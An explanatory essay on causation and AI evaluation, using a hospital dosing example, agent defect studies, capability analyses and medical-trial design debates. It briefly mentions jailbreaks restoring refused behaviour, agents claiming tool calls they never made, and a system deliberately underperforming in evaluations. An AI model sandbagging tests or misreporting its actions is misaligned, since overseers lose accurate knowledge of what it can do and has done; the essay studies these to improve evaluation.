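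This settles how to measure an average effect, but someone still has to decide whether the average is the figure to act on and which alternative to compare against. Hitchcock describes a drug trial in which 20% of patients recover on a placebo, 40% on a moderate dose and 90% on a strong dose. If the placebo and strong-dose groups are equal in size, 55% of the patients who did not get a moderate dose recover, so the moderate dose appears to prevent recovery. With more than five placebo patients for every two on the strong dose, it appears to promote recovery. Naming the alternative removes the ambiguity, because the moderate dose is better than the placebo and worse than the strong dose. The claim "Model B is safer" also needs a named alternative, which for a hospital might be Model A or nurses who look up every dose themselves.

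A claim about a population does not explain single events either. Glynn (2011), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, notes well-known cases in which a cause does not raise the probability of its effect. In one that Weinberger retells, a squirrel's kick makes a golf ball less likely to go into the hole, but the ball goes in anyway. Likewise, Model B could give a nurse a harmful answer to a question that Model A would have answered correctly. Installing Model B would then have caused that error, even if it prevented many other errors at the hospital.

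### Is Model B safer than Model A?

In the dosing example, C is using Model B instead of Model A, E is a harmful error, and the three strata are the contexts. Model B's error rate is 3 points lower than Model A's in long conversations and 12 points lower in other languages, but 1 point higher on short English questions. The claim "Model B is safer than Model A" therefore fails the unanimity test, including Skyrms's weaker version, and Eells would call the switch to Model B mixed. The claim is true by Dupré's test, because the average error rate in the original mix is 3% for Model B and 4.5% for Model A.

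That result depends on the mix. Let *l* be the share of long conversations and *o* the share of requests in other languages, with short English questions making up the rest. In percentage points, Model A's average error rate minus Model B's is

3*l* + 12*o* − (1 − *l* − *o*) = 4*l* + 13*o* − 1.

Model B is safer on average only if 4*l* + 13*o* is greater than 1, where *l* is the share of long conversations and *o* is the share of requests in other languages. For the original mix, the sum is 1.2 + 1.3 = 2.5. For a hospital where 90% of requests are short English questions, 8% are long conversations and 2% are in other languages, it is only 0.58. Model A errs on 2.58% of the hospital's requests and Model B on 3%, so Model A is the safer choice there.

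From the average alone, the hospital group could conclude only that it should install Model B. With Eells's narrower statements, it also knows that Model A is safer on short English questions and Model B on everything else, so it can send each request to the safer model. In the original mix this gives an error rate of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 3% = 2.4%, lower than either model achieves alone. Dupré could accept this, since he regards knowledge about a subpopulation as a supplement to the claim about the whole.

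Comparisons between two models can also be confounded if the models have handled different requests. Suppose the mostly English hospital has been running Model A and the original group has been running Model B. Their logged error rates are 2.58% and 3% respectively, so Model A looks safer, even though switching the original group to Model A would raise that group's error rate to 4.5%. A fair comparison gives both models the same requests or assigns requests to them at random.

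### Why one factor gets called the cause

Many factors contribute to any harmful answer, including the model, the wording of the question, the accompanying instructions and the lack of anyone to check the result, but people usually call one of them the cause. *A Disease by any other Name* (Smith, 2001) credits Germund Hesslow with distinguishing causal connection, whether a factor is a cause at all, from causal selection, which of the known causes to cite. When a barn burns down, people blame the match and not the oxygen, though the fire needed both. John Stuart Mill thought this choice was capricious and held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions.

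Hesslow (1984), in *What is a Genetic Disease?*, discusses phenylketonuria and lactose intolerance. In each, a genetic defect leaves a person without an enzyme, and a substance the enzyme would have processed builds up and does damage. Both count as genetic diseases, even though the substance comes from food and a special diet can prevent or ease the symptoms of phenylketonuria. This raises the question of why we call the gene the cause rather than the diet.

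One answer is that the gene, unlike diet, distinguishes patients from healthy people. Nearly everyone eats food containing phenylalanine, the substance involved in phenylketonuria, but very few people lack the enzyme. If nobody in a population could digest lactose and only some people drank milk, drinking milk would distinguish the sick from the well, and people there might reasonably say that milk causes the illness.

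Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argues that such a distinction is a real difference between causes and does not merely reflect people's interests. His example is a laboratory population of fruit flies with different eye colours. Many things could change a fly's eye colour, including the loss of some protein, but in these flies only one gene actually varied, and its variation fully explained the differences in colour. Waters calls the gene the actual difference maker and the other factors potential difference makers. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

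1. Once someone has chosen a population and a difference within it, the facts alone determine which factor made that difference.
2. Choosing the population and the difference only specifies the effect to be explained.
3. People's interests may guide the choice of effect, but that does not make the cause of the effect depend on their interests.
4. The actual difference maker is often the factor that people call "the" cause, so their choice often reflects a real distinction.

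Northcott accepts everything except the claim that choosing a population only specifies the effect, because the choice also limits which causes can qualify. Every fly in the experiment had the protein, so the lack of it could not have made a difference there, however large its effect would be elsewhere. This objection does not affect Waters's claim about what happens once the population is fixed, but it means that people's interests still help determine the cause through their choice of population.

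Smith accepts that dependence and proposes a rule for use once the population is known. A disease counts as genetic in a population if a gene makes most of its carriers ill and accounts for most cases of the disease. In his example, 1,000 out of 10,000 people carry the gene. The disease affects 800 carriers and 450 of the other 9,000 people. Smith attributes 760 of the carriers' cases to the gene, after allowing for carriers who would have fallen ill anyway. Those cases represent 76% of carriers and 61% of all 1,250 cases, so the disease is genetic in that population, though it might not be in another. Smith admits that only the audience's interests can decide which population to use, and as a safeguard he requires the speaker to name it.

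### Capability and context in AI agents

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, July 2026) reports an experiment that varied two possible causes of failure in AI agents, the model and its context. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools, and context is the material supplied along with the task. The experiment tested three models, each with a basic and an engineered context. The basic context had weak instructions, little reference material, loosely specified tools and few guardrails, all of which the engineered context improved. The tests covered healthcare and finance and ran to 10,000 turns, about 1,667 for each pairing of model and context. A turn counted as a defect if the agent did something unsafe, misused a tool, claimed a tool call it had not made or gave unsupported information.

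| Model | Basic context | Engineered context | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Llama 3, 8 billion parameters) | 98.44% | 52.13% | 46.3 points |
| Mid (Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters) | 49.79% | 0.54% | 49.3 points |
| Strong (Llama 4 Maverick) | 48.98% | 0.84% | 48.1 points |

The study is not independent, because its only author, Bousetouane, works at ProofAgent.ai, whose harness set the tasks and scored the answers. The paper also promotes a readiness index built into that harness. The main scorer was a small language model, with a larger one as a fallback. Bousetouane acknowledges that using the fallback changes the scoring model and that how often this happens should be reported. The tasks were designed to provoke failures, so the percentages do not estimate defect rates in ordinary use. All three models belong to Meta's older Llama family, and the label "strong" applies only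 within this study.

One strength of the design is that each model ran with both contexts in nearly equal numbers, so neither model nor context confounds the other. However, the instructions, reference material, tools and guardrails all improved together, so the design cannot show which part of the engineered context helped.

Engineered context passes the unanimity test across these models because it lowered the defect rate for all three. Moving from the mid model to the strong one fails the test, because the strong model had slightly fewer defects with the basic context but slightly more with the engineered one (14 versus 9). Chance could easily account for both differences. If the unanimity test were applied strictly, its result would depend on effects too small to detect in 10,000 turns.

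Bousetouane concludes that context had the largest observed effect. Averaged over the three models, it lowered the defect rate from 65.74% to 17.84%, or by 47.9 points. But moving from the weak model to the mid one lowered the rate from 75.28% to 25.16%, or by 50.1 points, which is more. Which factor comes out ahead depends on which agents and contexts are in the comparison:

| Agents in the population | Effect of context | Effect of the better model |
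|---|---|---|
| Mid and strong, both contexts | 48.7 points | 0.3 points |
| Weak and mid, both contexts | 47.8 points | 50.1 points |
| Weak and mid, engineered context only | Does not vary | 51.6 points |
| Strong only, both contexts | 48.1 points | Does not vary |

If a company runs only mid and strong models, context makes the difference between its good and bad agents. At a second company, which gives every agent the engineered context but still runs some weak models, the difference comes from the models. In Waters's terms, context is only a potential difference maker at the second company. It still matters there, because removing it from the mid models would raise their defect rate on these traps from about 0.5% to about 50%.

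The choice of measure matters too. The engineered context helped all three models about equally in percentage points, but it removed 47% of the weak model's defects and more than 98% of the others'. Percentage points give the number of defects avoided per hundred turns, so they are more useful for deciding where to spend effort on context. The 52% that remains is the relevant figure for deciding whether a weak agent is fit for use.

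A company might compensate for its weak models by giving them the engineered context, while its mid models get the basic one. On traps like these, it would see defect rates of 52.13% for the weak models and 49.79% for the mid models. Giving the mid models the engineered context, or replacing the weak models with mid ones and keeping their context, would lower the changed group's rate to 0.54%. A manager who saw only the two similar rates in the logs might wrongly conclude that neither the model nor the context matters much.

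## Being able to do something and doing it reliably

Error rates and average effects both need a population, but a claim that a model *can* do something seems not to need one. The argument goes like this:

1. "Model M can do X" means that it is possible for M to do X.
2. Whatever has happened is possible, so one genuine success proves the claim.
3. An evaluator may therefore test M in the most favourable setting available, without asking how often that setting occurs in use.

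This is partly right. A student who has once proved a hard theorem has shown an ability, and she doesn't lose it by failing when she has the flu. But the second step depends heavily on the word "genuine".

### Successes that prove nothing

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each output token (a word or piece of a word) at random. UNIFORM has some chance of printing any text, including a correct proof of any theorem, but nobody would conclude that it can do mathematics. Luck is also a problem in practice, because a program that guesses at random on ten questions with four options each will get at least one right about 94% of the time.

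Repeating the test rules out luck as the reason for a high score, but the model may still have seen the test items before. Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, because he has seen these same vases before and remembers their labels. He may still have no idea how to spot a forgery. They cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning. They also discuss BERT, an older language model that scored well on a test of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that reused enough of the premises' words. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

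A model's success can also depend on outside help. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will correctly reply 57, but the user has supplied the answer. A harness can also contain part of a solution. When Opus 4.6 succeeds at an ARC-AGI-3 game only with an engineered harness, the success is due to both, and anyone making a claim about the model alone has to establish how much the harness contributed. People can contribute too, so "Inexperienced programmers can write malware with this model" may be true even if "this model can write malware" is false.

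### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin start from the view they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. This rules out UNIFORM, but it doesn't rule out Kevin, who is reliable with his familiar vases, or the model that always outputs 57, which is also reliable under some conditions. They therefore add a condition borrowed from philosophical work on human abilities. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed if it tried.

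In their full analysis, model M is able to do X if and only if there is at least one set of background conditions under which, across the questions that test for X, M reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of its output.

The background conditions are everything outside the trained network, including the prompt, the rule for choosing each token from the network's scores, any hidden instructions a company places before the user's message, and any filter on the output. For Kevin, they would include the lighting and whether he may pick up the vases. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of the model as largely a convention. If evaluators hold a piece of software fixed in every test, they may as well treat it as part of the model.

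Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do X, which does not imply that the model has intentions. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the question changes in ways that matter for X, and stays the same when the question changes in ways that don't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model told to output 57 fails the first condition. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happens to output 57.

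To apply the analysis, an evaluator writes many questions, runs them under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that isn't an attempt, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions about doses. It refuses 400, attempts 600 and gets 570 right. The relevant figure for ability is its 95% success rate on the questions it attempts, but a nurse who uses it gets a correct answer only 57% of the time.

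The distinction also clarifies what different techniques do to a model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly makes it try less often. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think the ability survives, including that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) can bring the behaviour back. Putting worked examples in a prompt helps partly by getting the model to attempt the right task. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it does attempt the task.

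One counterexample is a model trained so well that no prompt can make it try to produce hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but we would want to say that training had removed the ability. Philosophers discuss a parallel case, a nervous dancer who dances well except when she tries to. One possible fix is to require that the model have some likely enough way of doing X.

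Another difficulty with the behavioural test is that it could make a brittle model appear highly able. Suppose a model gives the right dose for one wording of a question and the wrong dose for another. It has failed the second half of the test, so the evaluator counts its answers as non-attempts, discards them, and judges the model on the few questions that remain. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but they do not say how wide the range must be. A report that uses their method therefore needs to state how many outputs the evaluator discarded.

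### How a population returns

The argument at the start of this section holds for background conditions but not for tasks. In Harding and Sharadin's analysis, one favourable set of background conditions is enough to establish an ability. But the model must succeed "reliably" across questions, and reliability depends on which questions count, how much weight each kind gets and what success rate is high enough.

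Suppose that Model A attempts every question, and that the hospital group counts a model as able to answer dose questions safely if at least 95% of its answers contain no harmful error. Model A passes on the original mix of questions, with 95.5%. It fails after the clinics open abroad, with 91.6%, and on questions in other languages alone, with 85%. Whether Model A "can" answer safely therefore depends on the population of questions.

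Harding and Sharadin accept that the choice of test questions should depend on the purpose. If a company will use a model mainly to classify reviews of romantic comedies, its test should contain a larger share of those reviews. They also distinguish a generic ability from a deployment-specific one. Kevin has no generic ability to detect forgeries, but he could do the job for an auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has already seen. Conversely, a model behind a perfect content filter could still write hate speech, but no user would receive any.

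For a deployment-specific claim, the evaluator also can't choose the background conditions. The nurse can reword her question, but she can't change the hidden instructions, the token-picking rule or the harness. If Model A answers well only with a prompt that no nurse would think of, that ability is of no use to the hospital.

### Dangerous capabilities

Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, a model's success in a single situation may be cause for concern. One reason is that attackers can often retry. If a model writes a working exploit on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one that works. An attacker can usually test each exploit, whereas a nurse who asks a model a question gets one answer and may have no way to check it.

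Memorisation also matters less here. A model that recites a working recipe for a toxin from its training data may have shown no skill in chemistry, but the recipe still works. How much the user helped still matters, because an expert who did most of the work might have managed without the model.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound, because the evaluator may not have found the right prompt or tools. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of software flaw) in a benchmark. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

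Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, say that evaluators have no principled way to know when elicitation (the effort to bring out what a system can do) has gone far enough. For misuse by humans, though, evaluators only need to find more than attackers would, and they may have advantages such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose those advantages if the model's weights leak, and they may struggle to match a state with large resources. The standard is harder to meet for a system that pursues its own aims, because the system could deliberately underperform in the test or use abilities that nobody had elicited.

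A failure after strong elicitation is still better evidence that a model lacks an ability than a failure after one plain prompt. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computation needed to bring out an ability could indicate how hard it is to elicit. If a little extra training is enough to make a model do X, the model probably had the ability already.

Lower bounds also have limits. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score on a standard set of tasks predicts performance on other tasks from the same set, but real targets don't come from that set. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score of 71% does not mean it could exploit 71% of the buffer overflows in hospital software.

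An evaluator who wants to know whether GPT-4 Turbo is dangerous should therefore use the Naptime scaffolding, even if few users have anything like it. The same result would mislead a hospital that wanted to use the model to find flaws in its own software, because without similar scaffolding its results might be much closer to the 5%. A claim about danger should be based on the strongest setting, but a claim of dependable or safe use should be based on the setting people will actually use.

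### Half the time and most of the time

Even with the tasks and set-up fixed, the required success rate can greatly change how capable a model appears. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon at only about 3 hours.

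METR cautions that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But even if the true 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, requiring 80% success shortens it by a factor of more than five, to 3 hours. METR estimates horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length. A curve through those two points would reach 99% success only for tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolates too far to be an estimate of Mythos Preview's performance on short tasks, but it illustrates how little can be inferred about near-certain success from a 50% horizon.

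Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has broader evidence. It summarises a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers ran each task five times and used twelve metrics, which they grouped under four headings:

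| Heading | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether an agent gets the same results, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task |
| Robustness | How it copes with tool failures, changes in data format and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
| Safety | How often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results |

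Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined score for the first three headings improved only slightly. Agents often handled real technical faults well but failed when someone reworded the same request. Most could not predict which tasks they would get right.

The Princeton University researchers add that a company can target its precautions only if an agent keeps failing on the same tasks. They also point out that 90% accuracy might be enough for an agent that helps a person but not for one that works alone. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each task will get five in a row right only 59% of the time.

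The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks. Faulty tests also caused some of the apparent unreliability. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, errors in the answer key penalised confident agents that had been right. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. Newer models may be more reliable than those in the study. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer reliability from a rise in accuracy.

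### Common scales of difficulty

Some researchers hope to measure capability without reference to any particular population of tasks or models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes scales that apply to both tasks and models. A version with the same title and core method appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

Eleven of the 18 scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. Each scale has a rubric for rating how much a question demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers then tested 15 language models on those questions. For each model and scale, they fitted a curve to the success rate at each level of demand. An ability of 4 means the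 model has an even chance of correctly answering questions at level 4.

In the preprint's simple example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability. The *Nature* version applies the same reasoning to a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. The model scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another, although the designers of both claimed to measure mathematical reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical question on the easier benchmark demanded about level 2, while the harder benchmark had demands around 4 and even 5, so neither percentage measures the model's general reasoning ability.

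This approach accounts for some of the false successes above. The atypicality scale rates how unusual a question is, since a model is more likely to have seen a common one in training. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess. The volume scale accounts for tests that seem hard only because they combine many easy problems. If a test gives credit only when ten simple additions are all right, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will pass about 60% of the time, even though it is no worse at addition.

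Zhou and colleagues also found problems with the benchmarks. None of the 20 covered a wide range of demands on the abilities it was meant to test while keeping other demands low. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but they found that it mainly measures whether a model can attend to and search through the information in the question.

To test whether the scales can forecast success on new questions, the researchers trained a separate predictor on the demand ratings. They scored it by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The predictor averaged 0.84 on questions like those in its training data, 0.81 on new kinds of task and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question also scored about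 0.84 on familiar material, but its score fell further on new material.

The forecasts assume that the demand ratings capture what matters, so that questions with the same ratings form a homogeneous class, in Salmon's sense, for each model. The drop from 0.84 to 0.75 suggests that the ratings leave out something that differs between benchmarks. In the dosing example, no scale covers the language of a question, so a dose question in Portuguese may get almost the same ratings as its English original, even though Model A is far more likely to get the Portuguese version wrong.

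Another assumption is that models fail more often as demands rise. This was true on average, but the preprint begins by noting that models can solve very hard mathematics problems and still struggle with basic arithmetic. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what to make of a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur. He also warns against treating an abstract ability as a real thing inside the system before anyone has shown that the test measures it and that the result carries over to other settings. Burden raises these concerns as a supporter of measuring capabilities and a co-author of the *Nature* paper.

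The ability levels also depend on the questions used to measure them, so Zhou and colleagues go too far in calling the levels independent of any population. To find the success rate at level 4 in logical reasoning, the researchers used questions whose other demands ranged from 0 to 4. If most of those questions also required level 4 knowledge, the model would probably do worse than if they required none. The definition of ability also builds in a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for a hospital. Zhou and colleagues are right that one model's levels do not depend on the results of the other 14, which is an advantage over older statistical methods, where a model's score depends on which other models took the test.

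The paper also acknowledges that its rubrics cover only text and that its collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above, so it needs harder ones as models improve. Forecasting a model's success rate in a hospital also requires knowing the demands of the hospital's requests. The scales could help, because the hospital could use them to rate a sample of its own requests and compare the ratings with the abilities of several models, but the forecast would then use the deployment population.

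### What a finite test can certify

An evaluator only ever sees a finite number of answers. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out mathematically which capability claims a finite test can support. It defines a capability as a summary of how a model responds across a family of tasks. The average error and the absence of any errors are both such summaries, but establishing them for the same family takes very different evidence.

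Random sampling can certify an average without any assumptions about how the model works. Sometimes one test can also serve several populations. Take the hospital group's request mixes before and after the clinics open abroad, and suppose an evaluator samples from the mix halfway between them, with 45% short English questions, 30% long conversations and 25% questions in other languages. To estimate the original error rate, she counts each short English question as 0.60/0.45 of a question and each question in another language as 0.10/0.25. For Model A this gives, on average,

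0.45 × 2% × (0.60/0.45) + 0.30 × 6% + 0.25 × 15% × (0.10/0.25) = 4.5%.

With weights for the later mix, the same answers give 8.4%.

Wu and colleagues show how the cost of such a test depends on the overlap between populations. To estimate the error rates of *m* populations to within ε, with at most a probability δ of missing any of them, it is enough to use a number of questions proportional to

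(1 + V) × log(*m*/δ) / ε².

V measures how badly the best single sampling mix fits the population it fits worst. It is 0 if all the populations are the same. For the two hospital mixes, V is at most 0.14. If they had no requests in common, V would be 1, and the formula would give nearly twice as many questions. With *m* populations that share no requests, the evaluator can do little better than test each one separately.

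A claim that a model never makes an error is much harder to certify. For example, a program that adds two whole numbers below 1,048,576 has about 1.1 trillion possible input pairs. Suppose it either adds every pair correctly or fails on a hidden block of 1,001 consecutive pairs in some fixed ordering. A million random tests would have less than one chance in a thousand of hitting the block. Choosing each test based on earlier answers wouldn't help, because correct answers outside the block give no clue to its position.

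Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Even a small circuit can contain such a block, because "fail between these two numbers" is a short rule. The evaluator may ask more questions than it would take to describe the entire circuit and still be unable to tell a perfect circuit from a faulty one. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them.

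This gives a mathematical basis for part of Barnett and Thiergart's asymmetry. One example is enough to show that a model can help build a weapon, but the claim that no prompt will make it help covers every prompt, and even an evaluator with excellent tools could miss a small set of prompts that work. The million correct additions are still strong evidence that the program's average error rate on random pairs is very low, though they cannot show that it is zero.

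Knowledge of how a system works can make the stronger claim testable. One exception Wu and colleagues give is a parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in certain positions of a binary input is odd. If an evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, but not whether it uses the right positions, a few random tests are enough to check. Any wrong parity function gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so the chance that it passes ten random tests is 1 in 1,024. There is no comparable guarantee that a language model's errors are spread widely enough for a test to find them.

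## Arguments for uniform and for representative test conditions

An evaluator who wants to show more than a single success must choose the test conditions. The argument for testing every system under the same fixed conditions has four premises.

1. Fixed conditions remove noise, so smaller differences between systems become visible.
2. They make systems comparable, because no system gets easier questions or better tools than another.
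3. Other people can repeat the test and check the result.
4. An evaluator who holds everything else still can change one thing and see what it does, which isolates a mechanism.

The argument for a representative sample, one that resembles the deployment population, has three.

1. Evaluations inform decisions about use, such as whether a hospital should install Model A.
2. Effects vary with conditions. Model A is safer than Model B on short English questions and more dangerous elsewhere.
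3. A precise answer about the wrong population misleads. If the hospital tests Model A on 10,000 short English questions, it will get an error rate of about 2%, give or take 0.3 points. That looks reliable, but the rate in the hospital's own use is 4.5%.

Someone could accept all seven premises, since none contradicts another. The disagreement is about which of them matter for a given claim, and people in medicine, psychology, epidemiology and animal research have argued about this much longer than AI evaluators have.

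### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

Schwartz and Lellouch (1967), in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutical trials*, argued that researchers planned most trials of medical treatments badly because they had not decided what kind of question to ask. An explanatory trial tests a hypothesis about how a treatment works, while a pragmatic trial finds out which of two treatments doctors should choose.

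Merrick Zwarenstein retells their main example in the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*. A researcher compares radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a drug that may make tumours more sensitive to it. She should start radiotherapy on day 31 for both groups if she wants to know whether the drug has that effect. But to find out which treatment is better, she should treat the radiotherapy-only group at once, because no doctor would make those patients wait a month for no reason.

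The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in much the same way. Using the Standard harness is like making both groups wait, while using the Provider Adapter harness is like treating each group as a doctor would.

Explanatory and pragmatic researchers also treat dropouts differently. Patients who stop taking a drug reveal little about how it works, so an explanatory researcher may exclude them. A pragmatic researcher includes them because patients in ordinary care will also stop taking the drug. This choice can change a trial's result. When a statistician put the excluded patients back into the data from the anturane reinfarction trial, the drug's benefit was no longer statistically significant. Harding and Sharadin's test for abilities is explanatory in this sense because it discards questions that the model doesn't attempt.

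Schwartz and Lellouch also addressed the worry about noise. Researchers usually guard against announcing a difference where none exists. Someone who only has to choose between two treatments needs to avoid picking the worse one, and if they are equally good, either will do. Suppose the hospital draws a separate sample of requests for each model. To detect the difference between 4.5% and 3% by the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it needs about 2,500 requests per model. If it installs whichever model makes fewer errors, about 870 requests per model keep its chance of picking the worse one to 5%. Zwarenstein notes that trial researchers have not taken up this idea. It would not support a published claim that Model B is safer, but it lets a buyer run a representative test with fewer requests.

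Two trials from 1986 tested the same dose of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, in heart attack patients. ISAM, the more explanatory one, enrolled 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals and used a placebo. It excluded anyone over 75 or more than six hours past the first symptoms. GISSI enrolled 11,806 patients up to twelve hours after the first symptoms, in 176 Italian coronary care units, over 90% of the country's total. In GISSI, 10.7% of the patients who got the drug died within 21 days, compared with 13.0% of those who didn't. The ISAM researchers found no statistically significant difference in deaths.

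Zwarenstein treats this contrast as a success for pragmatic design, but much of the difference may come from the size of the trials. With 1,700 patients in two equal groups, an effect as large as GISSI's would reach statistical significance only about 30% of the time. The broad design helped indirectly, because the Italian doctors applied just two exclusion criteria and recorded little data, which made a huge trial affordable. But only 37% of the heart attack patients admitted to the units entered the trial, and more than half of the rest had arrived too late. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* adds that a doctor can't tell from a trial of this kind what the treatment will do for an 80-year-old man with high blood pressure and kidney failure. The nurse with a Portuguese question likewise can't tell from a representative test how well the model will answer it.

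AI evaluators can often avoid the choice medical researchers face between fair comparison and representativeness. One patient can't take both treatments from the same starting point, but two models can answer the same request. An evaluator can therefore get a fair comparison on a representative sample by giving both models the same thousand requests from a hospital's logs. Results are comparable only if every system gets the same tasks, but those tasks need not be artificial. Long conversations are an exception because what the user says next depends on the model's last reply. A nurse's recorded conversation with Model A can't show what she would have said to Model B.

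### Experiments that are not meant to generalise

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1978 that laboratory research on memory had made few new discoveries and used settings and materials far removed from people's lives.

Douglas Mook replied to criticism of this kind in 1983. He argued that many experimenters are testing a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory, and don't intend to generalise from their sample. One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a soft cloth figure rather than to a wire one that gave milk. The monkeys were captive orphans and didn't represent any wild population, but the result still counted against the theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them. Mook added that an artificial finding can be useful because it shows what can happen,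 even if it rarely does, and that artificiality sometimes strengthens a conclusion.

All three points apply to AI. An evaluator can isolate a mechanism with an unnatural test, such as deleting a model's hidden reasoning to see how much its score depends on that reasoning. A single working exploit shows what can happen. And if Model A gives a harmful answer to an evaluator's short, carefully written question, the typos and missing details of ordinary use are unlikely to make its answer safer.

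But Mook was defending experiments that test a prediction. A benchmark score often doesn't test a theory, and buyers tend to read it as a forecast. Mitchell (2012) describes how researchers respond to doubts that tightly controlled experiments apply elsewhere. Some argue, as Mook did, that the experiments advance theories, while others check whether the same causal relations hold in the field. A developer who advertises a score to hospitals needs evidence from the field.

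### Representative samples in epidemiology

Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argued more strongly against representative samples in *Why representativeness should be avoided*. They accept them for opinion polls and public health work, but not for science. Immunologists, for example, choose very unusual hamsters rather than a representative sample. The paper also cites Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who studied smoking and mortality among British doctors, a group that was not typical of the British public. Rothman and colleagues argue that scientists look for general statements, such as that rubbing wood in a certain way produces fire. Whether it does depends on the wood's dryness but not its shape, and a sample representative of the world's wood would not help anyone find that out.

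They also argue that a researcher who wants to know whether an effect differs between groups should study equal numbers from each. A representative sample contains too few people from the small groups, and its overall result is only a weighted average of the groups' results.

The dosing example supports them here. Suppose the hospital can check 900 of Model A's answers. A sample in the original proportions contains 540 short English questions, 270 long conversations and 90 questions in other languages. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for the rate in other languages is 3.8 points with this sample and 2.1 points with 300 questions from each stratum. The hospital doesn't lose precision on the overall rate by using equal samples. If it weights the three results by their share of use, the standard error of the average is 0.67 points with equal samples and 0.68 with the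 representative one.

To do this, the hospital has to know the shares of use and that language matters, and its 300 questions in other languages must be representative of those nurses ask. A representative sample will include Portuguese questions in proportion to their use even if nobody has thought about language, although an analyst who looks only at the average may not notice them. The epidemiologists Stang and Jöckel objected that representative samples are useful when effects vary. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher rejected this objection in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (2014). On these figures, Rothman and his colleagues were right about subgroups that researchers already know, but not obviously right about unknown ones.

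The journal invited three commentaries, which broadly agreed with the paper. In *On representativeness*, Elwood (2013) argued that researchers who study causes need valid comparisons, which they can get from volunteers. UK Biobank, for example, is a large British health study that recruited only about 5.5% of the people it approached. But Elwood called representativeness "critical" for a study that measures how often something happens. In their rebuttal, *When it comes to scientific inference* (2013), Rothman and colleagues said that Elwood had summed up their view, and quoted his remark that critics confuse statistical inference with scientific inference.

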